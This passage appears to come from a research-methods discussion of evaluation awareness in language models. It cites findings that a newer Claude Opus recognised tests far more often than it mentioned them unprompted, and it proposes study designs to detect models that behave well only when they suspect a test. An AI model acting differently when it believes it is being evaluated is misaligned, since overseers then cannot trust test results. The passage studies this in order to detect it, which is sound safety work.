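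A model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterward, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one, but it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

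Researchers can include requests from real users among the prompts and ask every version of the model, after each conversation, whether the conversation was a test. They should then check whether advice improves as much on natural-looking prompts as on obvious tests. They should sort the prompts by the untrained model's judgments, since training may change which prompts a model recognizes as tests. In a similar check, Kaplan found no less drift on his most test-like questions than on the others, though he couldn't rule out that recognizing tests had an effect. A model that behaves well on anything resembling a test, but not elsewhere, could still pass every part of this study. Researchers would have to examine its behavior after release to detect this.
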